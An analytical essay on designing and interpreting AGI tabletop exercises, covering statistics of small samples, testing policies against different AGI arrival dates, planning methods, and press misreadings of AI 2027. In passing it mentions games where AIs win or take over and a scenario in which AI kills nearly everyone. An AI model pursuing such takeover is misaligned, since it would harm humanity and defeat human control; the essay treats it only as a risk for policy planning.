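When a team in Intelligence Rising was ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator in almost every game explicitly offered it the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in their 43 games delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

The players knew about the risks. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where worry about AI is common. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Any bias from the choice of players should therefore have been towards caution.

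There are also reasons to discount the result. Deploying the AI is the climax of a four-hour game, a rival may be about to deploy its own, and a bad dice roll does no real harm. Some players probably just wanted to see what would happen. The teams that held back in this game did so earlier, for example by pausing development before anyone reached AGI.

The evidence is mostly the pooled recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns as happening "often" or "in a large minority" of games, without giving counts. They acknowledge these limits and add that they compared notes over the years, so their recollections aren't independent.

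Some apparent findings about actors and institutions come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that in the games China coordinated its companies more successfully than the United States, largely because it could nationalise them easily. But facilitators made American teams pass extra checks to nationalise a company, which stood for opposition in Congress or the courts. The rule may be realistic, but it means the games couldn't have shown the two systems to be equally good at nationalising.

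The games offer somewhat better evidence on elections. The United States holds a presidential election every two rounds, and the facilitator rolls a die for the result, taking into account conditions such as unemployment. A change of president is therefore partly random, which is the closest the game comes to random assignment. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher called the race between AI developers "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". This finding still depends on how players imagine each party, and the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other.

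The same caution applies to how players portrayed China. They played its government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the facilitators say that they themselves have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But most of those players were Europeans and Americans, so their portrayals reflect Western expectations of Beijing and are weak evidence of what it would do.

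The designers may have missed a policy comparison they were well placed to make. Players in government teams often struggled to think of effective rules, and in 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" based on recent research on how to govern advanced AI. They left games that used it out of the analysis. Comparing games with and without the tree would show whether governments do better when given a list of policy options, if the organisers ran both versions in the same period with similar players.

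### A pause led by Washington and a pause sought by Beijing

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises. A participant in two of them described games that differed mainly in which government was trying to stop the race.

In one game, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried government, and it wanted to avoid both human extinction and American dominance through AI. The remaining players, including the AI companies and Europe, behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

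The participant's explanation is bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and gets no deal, it can still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would rather have a share of the future than lose, so it will take almost any offer. China has fewer chips and less influence abroad, and nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't fear a takeover. In the game, China couldn't even get Brazil, an economic partner, to back its proposal.

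As a comparison of outcomes, two games prove very little. Suppose that the choice of government made no difference and that humans win any such game with probability *p*. The chance of seeing a human win in the American game and an AI win in the Chinese one is then

*p* × (1 − *p*)

which can be as high as 25%. Luck alone could therefore produce this result one time in four. The AI player also draws the AI's goals at random, from a set that includes harmless and dangerous ones, so the two games may have had different AIs. The organisers could remove that source of luck by using the same goals in both.

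The explanation is more useful than the score because people can check it without playing again. It depends on how large the American lead in chips is, how much China fears losing the race, and what other countries would risk to support a pause. But the two games can't separate the effect of caution from the effect of strength, because the designers made the leading country cautious in one and the trailing country cautious in the other. A third game, with a cautious China that is ahead in chips, would help show which matters.

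Timing could also explain the result. Optimal China began about nine months before superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. China may have lost because its position was weak, because it played too timidly, or because it had too few months to build a coalition. If the American game began earlier, the two games differed in lead time as well as in actor.

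### A wargame that varies its assumptions

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a much better model of systematic variation. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, set a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and played it 24 times. The year was practical. According to the television station WNEP, CSIS chose it because published military budgets went no further. The method was:

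1. Find the most likely value for each key assumption through interviews and existing research. Together these values make the "base scenario".
2. Play the base scenario three times.
3. Change assumptions to other plausible values, in what the researchers call "excursion cases", and play those.
4. Decide battles by rules that stay the same from the first run to the last. The rules for shipping Chinese troops, for example, draw on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands.
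5. Record on a scorecard how each changed assumption affects the likely result.

The assumptions covered political decisions, such as who joins the war, as well as military readiness, weapons and infrastructure. In most versions Taiwan stayed autonomous, but everyone suffered terrible losses.

The scorecard let Cancian and colleagues identify what the result depended on. They concluded that an invasion fails only if Taiwan's ground forces hold, Taiwan has its weapons before the war starts, American forces join the fighting quickly, the United States can fight from its bases in Japan, and it can strike the Chinese fleet in large numbers from a safe distance. Governments can work on each of these conditions. CSIS has continued to run its games many times. At CSIS's *Report Launch* for a later game about a Chinese blockade, Cancian said it had been run 26 times.

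An AGI exercise can copy most of this. RAND's first 52 runs were enough for two studies of that size, but RAND spread them over nine crises, averaging fewer than six runs each. That was reasonable for finding problems nobody had thought of. A series meant to rank policies would need many more runs of a single crisis.

The combat rules are harder to copy. Cancian and colleagues could base them on past landings and missile data, but nobody has seen a government respond to AGI. If an AGI game had equally detailed rules, 24 runs would mostly measure the designers' guesses precisely. Until there is better evidence, designers should probably apply the CSIS method to what players decide and let specialists judge whether those decisions would work.

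### How much a few runs can show

"All four groups agreed" sounds conclusive. Suppose that a share *r* of all the groups RAND might have invited would raise a certain point. The chance that four groups out of four raise it is *r*⁴. The lowest share for which this chance is at least 5% is

*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

so four out of four is compatible with a point that slightly fewer than half of all groups would raise. A result of none in *n* runs works the same way, and the highest share it allows is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

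| Result | True rates it is compatible with |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% or more |
| 6 of 6 | 61% or more |
| 10 of 10 | 74% or more |
| 0 of 43 | About 7% or less |

Mixed results are even less informative. If two groups out of four raise a point, the usual 95% interval for the share of such groups that would raise it runs from about 7% to 93%.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but they aren't. RAND found some of its players through recommendations from earlier invitees, and three people facilitated all 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *ρ* measures how alike its members are. With about 14 games per facilitator and a made-up *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is about 2.3, so the 43 games count as about 18 independent ones and the bound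 rises from 7% to 15%.

The right denominator may also be below 43, because some games ended before anyone could deploy the AI and the facilitator didn't offer the choice in every game. If groups faced the choice in 30 games, the bound would be about 10% before any correction for clusters. These rates describe groups like the ones that played, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how often a real company would wait.

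Comparing two versions takes more runs than most organisers expect. With four runs of each, only a complete split between the versions is convincing. Suppose that four groups play the base version, four play the version with a fund, and organisers record whether each group recommends new borrowing. If all four base groups recommend it and none of the others do, luck would produce that result only once in 70 times. If one of the fund groups also recommends borrowing, the probability rises to about one in 14, which is too high to rule out luck.

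The finance ministry could get more from the same effort by pairing its runs. It would invite 24 people to each session, divide them by lot into two rooms, and give the rooms briefings that differ only in whether the fund exists, so that the players in both rooms come from the same pool on the same day. Suppose the room without a fund sets aside more money in all six of six sessions. If the fund made no difference, chance would produce a result that consistent, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. Six sessions take 144 people, which is a lot for one comparison but fewer than the nearly 200 the ministry would need to play all four versions four times with groups of 12.

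If the ministry can afford only one session, the private slips will be its best evidence. Suppose that ten of the 12 players without a fund write down a large sum, but only four of the 12 with a fund do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. The slips measure first reactions to a briefing and can't show what a cabinet would decide after an argument, but the organisers can still use them to choose which comparison should get the other five sessions.

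## Testing the conclusions against earlier and later dates

In every run the finance ministry has planned so far, AGI arrives on 1 December 2028. Even if every session led to the same conclusion, the ministry would learn nothing about what officials should do if AGI arrived in 2027 or 2035. This is the main objection to fixed dates, and the choice between an emergency order and an inspection agency was a simple example. Adding a third policy makes the problem harder, because the best policy overall may not be the best at either the earliest or the latest date.

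### Three policies and three dates

Suppose a government can build only one of three things. All the numbers are invented.

- Emergency powers over AI companies are worth 30 and take six months to build.
- A regulator that licenses advanced AI is worth 60 and takes 30 months.
- A verified treaty, under which countries inspect one another's AI projects, is worth 90 and takes 72 months.

The government starts work today, and AGI arrives after 12, 48 or 120 months, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A policy that isn't ready when AGI arrives is worth nothing.

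| Policy | 12 months | 48 months | 120 months | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Regulator | 0 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Treaty | 0 | 0 | 90 | 27 | 60 |

The best policy is different for each date. A policy's regret is the gap between its result and that of the best policy for the same date. If the government builds emergency powers and AGI takes 120 months, the result is 30 when it could have been 90, so the regret is 60.

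A group that plays the 12-month version will recommend emergency powers, which is the right choice in that version. But given these probabilities, emergency powers give the government an expected 30 points, 12 fewer than the regulator's 42.

A second exercise at 120 months wouldn't solve this. That group would recommend the treaty, so the organisers would compare only powers and the treaty. Nobody would propose the regulator, which isn't the best option at either date but is the best single choice across both. Players therefore need to score every option at every date, including the options they reject.

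Emergency powers, the 12-month advice, have the highest expected value for anyone who assigns at least 50% probability to the 12-month case and no more than a third to the 120-month case. Someone who assigns 60% to 12 months and splits the rest evenly would score the powers at 30, the regulator at 24 and the treaty at 18.

The regret column doesn't use probabilities, so a group that can't agree on a forecast can still use it. But the answer depends on which dates are on the list. Without the 120-month case, the powers and the regulator would tie, each with a largest regret of 30.

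### Building in order and buying time

The regulator comes out ahead only because the government can build just one of the three options. Suppose it can build all three, one after another, and gets the value of the best one that is ready when AGI arrives. If it starts with the powers, they are ready in month 6, the regulator in month 36 and the treaty in month 108. Each is ready before the date at which it is the best option. The sequence is worth 30, 60 or 90 depending on the date, and its expected value is 60, the same as if the government knew the date in advance. In the reverse order, the treaty is not ready until month 72, so the government has nothing if AGI arrives in month 12 or 48, and the expected value falls to 27.

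The 12-month group therefore found the right first step, and the harm comes if the government stops there. The group's conclusion holds up at all three dates if it means starting with emergency powers, but not if it means building them instead of a regulator. Organisers can find out which a group means by asking whether the two options compete for the same money, staff or votes in parliament. They often will, because a government that uses up its support in parliament on emergency powers may not have the votes to create a regulator.

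Estimates of build time can be wrong too. If a policy takes ten months longer than planned, the effect is the same as if AGI arrived ten months sooner. A regulator started today could run 18 months late and still be ready for the 48-month date, but a new public body that needs legislation could easily run that late.

If the 12-month exercise lets players order a pause that adds 24 months, a pause moves AGI's arrival to month 36. The regulator, which opens in month 30, is then worth 60 instead of nothing. A pause of less than 18 months wouldn't help the regulator, and the treaty would need a pause of 60 months. If the pause works with probability *s*, the regulator is worth 60*s* on average, so it beats the powers only if *s* is above 50%.

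So the same group could recommend emergency powers if the date is fixed, and a pause plus a regulator if the date can be changed. It might also need both, since the government may have no legal way to order a pause without emergency powers. The powers take six months to set up, which leaves six months to spare.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed a method for this kind of problem long before its AGI games. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a tool for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends into a most likely world. They thought this reasonable during the Cold War but risky after it, when no single future was very likely. Their planners start from an existing plan and look for the assumptions that could break it:

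1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that some plausible event could overturn within the period of the plan.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be better.
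5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure.

By this definition, an assumed AGI date is an important assumption whenever the conclusion is date-sensitive. A later book with the same title, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with someone who has an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to be repaired is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. In the three-policy example, a pause is a shaping action because it tries to stop AGI from arriving early, and emergency powers are a hedge against an early arrival.

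Dewar and colleagues object to combining all the known threats into one worst-case world and writing a detailed plan for it, a habit also common in AGI exercises. When one threat recedes, nobody can tell which actions to drop without starting the plan again. An exercise might assume that AGI arrives next year, a rival is close behind, and nobody can reliably control the systems. If new evidence then pushes the expected date back five years, the organisers need to know which recommendations they made because of the date and which because of the rival. They can keep track by writing the assumption behind each recommendation next to it.

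Planners can postpone an action if they expect to have enough time to complete it after a warning that the assumption is failing. If no warning is likely, they can still postpone it if they could act quickly enough once the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider starting now.

Suppose that reliable signs of AGI would appear 12 months before it arrives. Emergency powers take six months to build, so the government could wait for the signs before starting on them. It would have to start on the regulator and the treaty earlier, because each takes more than 12 months. This is consistent with the 12-month group's advice to build the powers first, because if AGI were 12 months away, the signs would already be visible and the government should start on the powers today. A government that doubts it would recognise the signs also has a good reason to build the powers first.

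Dewar and colleagues also work backwards from the earliest plausible failure. If an assumption is safe for 25 years and the response takes eight, nobody needs to act for 17 years. In the three-policy example, work on the regulator has to start by month 18 for it to be ready for the 48-month date, and work on the treaty has to start by month 48 for it to be ready for the 120-month date.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. They found such signposts fairly easily for weapons, because a public demonstration comes before deployment by a roughly known interval. Political signposts were much harder to find. A workshop failed to identify any single event that would clearly show that the Army was turning from world policing to domestic work.

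The oil company Shell did better when it was considering a gas platform whose profits depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet share of the gas market. Its planners reasoned that the limit would end only if the Soviet Union opened up, and they identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The equivalent for AGI would be an event that has to happen before it, such as AI companies handing most of their research to AI. This would be easier to misrepresent than a Kremlin appointment, since a company may want to exaggerate it to investors or hide it from regulators.

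Hedging can also undermine shaping, because preparing for a bad outcome may make it more likely. For example, a government that stockpiles chips while negotiating a pause, in case the pause fails, may convince its rival that it plans to cheat.

The method deals with one failed assumption at a time. Nine assumptions can fail in 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues judge that trying to cover them all would paralyse the planning. They allow exceptions for combinations that clearly matter. Combinations that include the arrival date probably qualify, because the date affects who is ahead and how well people can control the AI. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing could prove in the short term that the method works, and instead cite planners who found it useful.

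### Robust decision making

A later RAND method, robust decision making, tests a policy against many futures at once. It suits situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely each future is. AGI fits this description well, since informed people's median forecasts range from 2028 to 2045. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of trying to predict the long-term future. They look for near-term strategies that do reasonably well across a very wide range of futures, often because the strategies can adapt.

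*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, in which analysts start with a proposed strategy, use computer models to find the conditions under which it fails, revise it, and test it again. Traditional analysts instead start with a best estimate of the future and choose the best action for it.

The three-policy example is simple enough to do this by hand:

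| When AGI arrives | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Before month 6 | None is ready |
| Months 6 to 29 | Emergency powers |
| Months 30 to 71 | Regulator |
| Month 72 or later | Treaty |

The winner changes exactly at the build times. An organiser who knows roughly how long each policy takes can therefore work out before anybody plays which dates to test. The powers win at both 12 and 24 months, so testing those dates would miss the change that testing 24 and 36 months would reveal.

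The regulator does badly when AGI arrives before month 30, so the next step is to revise it. Suppose the government opens it in stages, with a small office after ten months that can demand safety data from companies, worth 20, and the full regulator after 36 months, worth 60. The staged regulator is worth 20 at the earliest date and 60 at the other two, which gives it an expected value of 48. That is six points more than the original, even though the full version opens half a year later. A government that can afford only one institution would do well to choose the staged regulator. Players looking only for the best policy at 12 months would probably not have thought of it.

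Organisers shouldn't copy Lempert and colleagues' computer modelling, at least for now. Their example was sustainable development, which has decades of data on population, growth and pollution. A model of how governments and AI companies behave around the arrival of AGI would mostly contain its designers' guesses. But records of how long governments have taken to set up regulators and sign treaties are a decent basis for a range of build times.

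### A test for date-sensitivity

An organiser can test most conclusions without a model, in seven steps:

1. Write each recommendation as an action that a named office could begin.
2. Estimate its build time from the day of play, including the time to pass a law or hire staff. Ask someone who has set up something similar, and write down a short and a long estimate.
3. Choose one earlier and one later date. The earlier date should be too soon for the group's favourite policy. The later date should leave enough time for the best policy that the group rejected as too slow. If another policy's build time falls between two of the dates, consider a fourth date.
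4. Run the exercise again at the new dates with new groups. If that costs too much, keep the same group and spend the last 20 minutes on the new dates.
5. Ask each player to score every option privately at every date.
6. Mark each conclusion "date-sensitive" or "not date-sensitive", and note roughly when it changes. If the players split, mark it "unclear".
7. For each date, name the signs that would suggest it is coming, the person who will watch for them, and what that person should do.

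This produces at least three versions, counting the original. Dewar and colleagues say experience in business planning suggests three to six, because more become unwieldy and fewer suggest a lack of imagination.

Discussing new dates with the same group gives weaker evidence than a fresh run. Players who have just argued for an emergency fund may defend it at the next date to stay consistent. The organisers can reduce this effect by having half the groups consider the earlier date first and the other half the later one. They also need a new briefing for a distant date.

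Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before advising the Army on its role. Fourteen completed all three rounds. The researchers wanted the questions because they showed which changes the experts thought possible and important. The organiser of an AGI exercise could run a short version before testing the later date, and some of the questions will make good signposts.

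The finance ministry's finished test might look like this. The entries are invented, and the build times are counted from the day of play, 1 December 2026.

| Recommendation | Build time | AGI in December 2027 | AGI in December 2028 | AGI in December 2035 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint an official who can approve emergency payments | 2 months | Ready | Ready | Ready | Not date-sensitive |
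| Set up an emergency fund | 15 months | Too late | Ready | Ready, but the money sits idle for over seven years | Date-sensitive |
| Tax the profits of AI companies | 36 months | Too late | Too late | Ready | Date-sensitive |

The group that played the 2028 version would have rejected the tax as too slow, which is reasonable if AGI arrives in 2028 but could be a mistake if it arrives in 2035. The scenario already contains a signpost, which is that AI does half of the leading companies' research by early 2028. If that hasn't happened by then, the ministry has a reason to start work on the tax. It can't use the same signpost to decide on the fund, because the signpost would come about ten months before AGI and the fund takes 15 months.

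### When "no-regret" leaves out the date

Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had launched the cyberattack. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

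A policy is "no-regret" only relative to the cases considered. The players considered several possible attackers, including China, terrorists and a rogue AI, but they did not consider different dates, so nobody had tested whether the same responses would suit a crisis in three months or in ten years.

Some conclusions would probably suit both earlier and later dates. Officials can isolate a data centre in days if they have the legal power and know which one to isolate. Doing so would be far more disruptive in 2035, though, if hospitals and payment systems had come to rely on the AI running there.

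Cyberdefences take years to improve, so most of the work would be unfinished if a crisis came early. Half-finished defences still help, unlike a half-finished treaty, so they are a reasonable choice for a government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive. They also help against ordinary criminals.

Of these responses, the plan for robots depends most on the assumed date. A plan written for the machines of 2026 will soon be out of date, because both the number and the kinds of robots will change. If the assumed date were ten years away, manufacturers would also have time to build in the shutdown switches that players wanted, which would change the plan. Organisers can still call all of these responses "no-regret", as long as they add "with respect to who attacked".

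### Exercises that vary the capability or the pace

Some organisers fix the year and vary how capable AI has become. At the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston in October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters evaluated the economic effects of AI by 2030 under three scenarios, from modest improvements on existing systems to powerful general agents. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also sets its scenarios in a single year and varies the level of AI progress, up to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

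This design is the reverse of a fixed-date AGI exercise. All its scenarios are set in 2045, so the organisers don't have to invent a different background world for each, and differences in the participants' answers are more likely to come from the AI itself. It also includes a world where AGI hasn't arrived, which most AGI games leave out.

Varying the level of AI can't replace testing other dates. In all three Threshold scenarios, an agency that takes four years to build would be ready by 2030, and a treaty that takes ten would not. Participants can judge whether a policy suits a particular level of AI, but not how an earlier or later date would affect a government's ability to have it ready in time.

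The Canadian workshop had the same design. Cass-Beggs and da Mota match each scenario with its own responses. If AI stalls, governments should promote its adoption and strengthen cyberdefences. If uncontrollable superintelligence is likely, they should cooperate to prevent anyone from developing it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend using scenarios to test how robust a policy is, but to do that they would need to take one response, such as promoting adoption, and ask what it would do in the other four scenarios. If AI were becoming uncontrollable, for example, rapid adoption could give it access to more systems.

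The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* comes closer, because its scenarios differ in pace. The Centre, a European think tank, chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether there is a binding international safety agreement. The researchers discarded any of the 512 possible combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, starting with pairs and triplets of answers, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They took feedback from 20 experts and gave the scenarios no probabilities.

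The scenarios fall into five families, and each has its own rate of growth in the computing power of the largest training run:

| Family | Yearly growth at first | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 × | About 98 × |
| Big AI | 3 × | 243 × |
| Diplomacy and Arms Race | 3.25 × | About 363 × |
| Take-off | 3.5 × | About 525 × |

The last column uses simple compounding. The Centre also assumes that growth slows over time, most of all in Plateau, so the gap between its families is larger than the column shows. It warns that computing power and capability don't grow at the same rate.

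Its other measure, RE-Bench, is a better guide to dates. This test of AI research skills scores the best AI of 2024 at 0.75, where 1 is the level of a strong reference solution. The Centre assumes yearly gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. In the Take-off family, progress speeds up sharply after a score of 1.5. AI would reach that score in three to four years at the faster rates, or roughly 2028, and in about seven to 15 years at the slower rates, which means the 2030s. A date test needs this comparison. The Centre describes the numbers as illustrations and stopped updating them in April 2025, so a designer would need newer ones.

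The Centre's choice of which combinations to remove limits what readers can learn about pace from its scenarios. It dropped arms races between the United States and China in worlds where AI can't automate AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without the gains from automation. This judgement is defensible, but it links fast progress to rivalry, so nobody can use the set to test whether a policy for an arms race would still work if progress were slow. Events within the scenarios also often determine the pace. A major AI incident slows computing growth in the Diplomacy scenarios, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one of the Arms Race endings.

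The set is more useful for finding signposts. Some storylines share their early years. Arms Race and Diplomacy, for example, follow the same path up to 2027, so a government could not use any signpost from before the split to work out which of the two it was in. The slowest and fastest families would diverge in computing power only gradually. The largest training run in Take-off is 1.4 times as big as in Plateau after one year and about twice as big after two, before allowing for the slowdown. If AGI arrived in 12 months, a government that waited for this difference to become clear would be too late.

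### Which mistake costs more

Some people think the date test is less necessary than it looks, because the two possible errors aren't equally bad. If a government prepares for AGI in 2028 and it comes in 2045, the government has wasted some money. If it prepares for 2045 and AGI comes in 2028, the result could be a catastrophe. They conclude that organisers should choose an early date and accept the waste.

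In symbols, let *p* be the chance that AGI comes early, *L* the loss that preparing would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of preparing if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With an invented loss of 100 and a cost *C* of 5, the government should prepare if it thinks the chance of early AGI is about 5% or more. If *C* is 50, the chance has to be above 33%. The argument therefore depends on *C* being small.

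People disagreed about *C* on Astral Codex Ten when discussing the AI Futures Project's plan for a long slowdown. Scott Alexander had written that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and it doesn't much matter what anyone does. One commenter supposed that the plan's supporters would rather damage a world with ordinary AI than one with superintelligence, and mostly agreed. Another thought that slowing ordinary AI would mean a few more years of problems that society already lives with.

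Others replied that the damage would be serious. A slowdown would delay medical and scientific gains, and one commenter doubted that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would exist if governments had slowed AI development a decade ago. An opponent answered that a slowdown could spare narrow systems like AlphaFold. The first commenter thought that a slowdown that early would have affected it anyway, because it uses the same kind of neural network as the systems a slowdown would target. Several worried about enforcement, because a government that can raid illegal data centres can also raid its critics, and it would keep that power whether or not AGI ever came.

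The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world at roughly the speed of earlier technologies. They argue that compromise between the two views is unlikely to work because some measures that help in one future do harm in the other. Restricting who can build advanced AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates the market in a few companies. Encouraging open-source AI spreads the ability to defend against misuse, but it could release a system that nobody can control. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which help in both futures.

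Suppose the invented emergency powers do half a point of harm a month, through misuse and lost investment, until AGI arrives. They are then worth 27 if AGI arrives after 12 months, 9 if it arrives after 48 months, and −27, a net harm, if it arrives after 120 months. Counting this harm lowers their expected value from 30 to 3.6. A law that makes the powers lapse after two years unless parliament renews them would limit the loss.

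Both sides seem right about different measures. The unequal-cost argument is strong for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful anyway, such as drafting emergency laws, requiring companies to report on their systems, or improving the detection of new diseases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that even if AI stopped improving in 2026, the spread of existing systems would transform economies, so some preparation would be useful without AGI. The argument is weak for licensing, export controls and emergency powers, because they create groups with an interest in keeping them. Organisers should estimate *C* for each recommendation, and could ask players what each one would do if AGI never came.

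A later date doesn't fully represent the "normal technology" view, because Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how AI will change the world as well as when. A scenario in which AGI appears suddenly in 2045 changes only the date. To test a policy against their view, organisers need a version in which AI keeps improving, businesses adopt it slowly, and no single day counts as AGI's arrival.

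One sceptic in the same discussion suggested how people who disagree about dates could still agree on a plan. He expected no explosive progress, but promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed yearly economic growth above 10%, drove unemployment above 20%, or created a provable security threat on the scale of an AI developing a bioweapon in a laboratory. He thought people who expect a fast takeoff should accept these terms, since they believe at least one of the conditions will be met.

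His first two thresholds are clear and hard to fake, but they would come very late. Statistical offices publish growth figures after the fact, and in a fast takeoff a government that waited until growth passed 10% to start building a regulator that takes 30 months to set up would finish far too late. The thresholds work better as triggers for measures prepared in advance. A government could draft the law, train the inspectors and negotiate the text of an agreement now, and have the costly parts take effect only if one of the conditions is met.

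## Reporting the results and reusing the exercise after the date has passed

The finance ministry now knows which of its recommendations depend on the date. It still has to write them up for ministers and journalists who didn't take part in the exercise, and many of them will remember little except the year. *AI 2027* is a well-documented example of what happens after a scenario is published, because its authors have published their changing estimates, corrected newspapers that misread them, and graded the scenario against events.

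### What the year in *AI 2027* stood for

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its story as the team's best guess and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", whereas RAND runs its games for preparedness. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people to write the story, and it has now run its game over 30 times.

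That game begins at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. Since the game assumes that such an AI exists in April 2027, playing it can't provide evidence that one will, and can only help with what governments and companies might do afterwards.

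By the time *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was neither Kokotajlo's median nor Lifland's. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. The foreword had no note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were somewhat later until 22 November 2025.

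The format also made the authors look surer of the date than they were. Lifland said they wrote two endings partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. But both endings share the same 2027, so readers saw uncertainty about the outcome but not about the year. Readers could also easily take the website's detailed timelines forecast for the calculation that produced the date. Lifland said the team finished that forecast late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning.

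Scott Alexander openly acknowledged that the date was uncertain in the subtitle of his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, which reads "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people repeat titles much more often than subtitles.

### How the press and critics read it

Reading *AI 2027* as a prediction was fair, given its stated goal. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's blog post, reads it that way and makes competing predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. This response is useful because its predictions can turn out to be wrong.

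The press mostly went wrong by treating the year as a confident prediction. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*:

- Some implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with a model's output at median settings, and reported the gap as a delay.
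- Some attributed numbers on the project's website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings.

The second error is to compare a most likely year with a later median. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from about mid-2028, at publication, to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 in the title gives about three and a half years, but the extra year is only the gap between his most likely year and his median at publication.

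*Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the story, 2027 is the year AI becomes superhuman. In the darker ending, it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The articles covered a forecasting model the project released in December 2025, so they came out after the authors added their note to the foreword. A disclaimer inside the document evidently wasn't enough. Corrections didn't do much either. In the discussion below *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one of the authors reported writing to every publication's contact address and getting only one reply, which denied any error.

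Some later coverage was more careful in the article than in the headline. In September 2026, Perfil put 2027 and the death of everyone in the headline of *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate*, but noted further down that 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü announced in the headline of *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that "it" would begin in 2028. In the article, Kokotajlo puts superintelligence by 2029 at about 50% and expects mass unemployment to start between 2028 and 2030.

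### Later, then earlier

These are the two authors' published medians for expert-level AI:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

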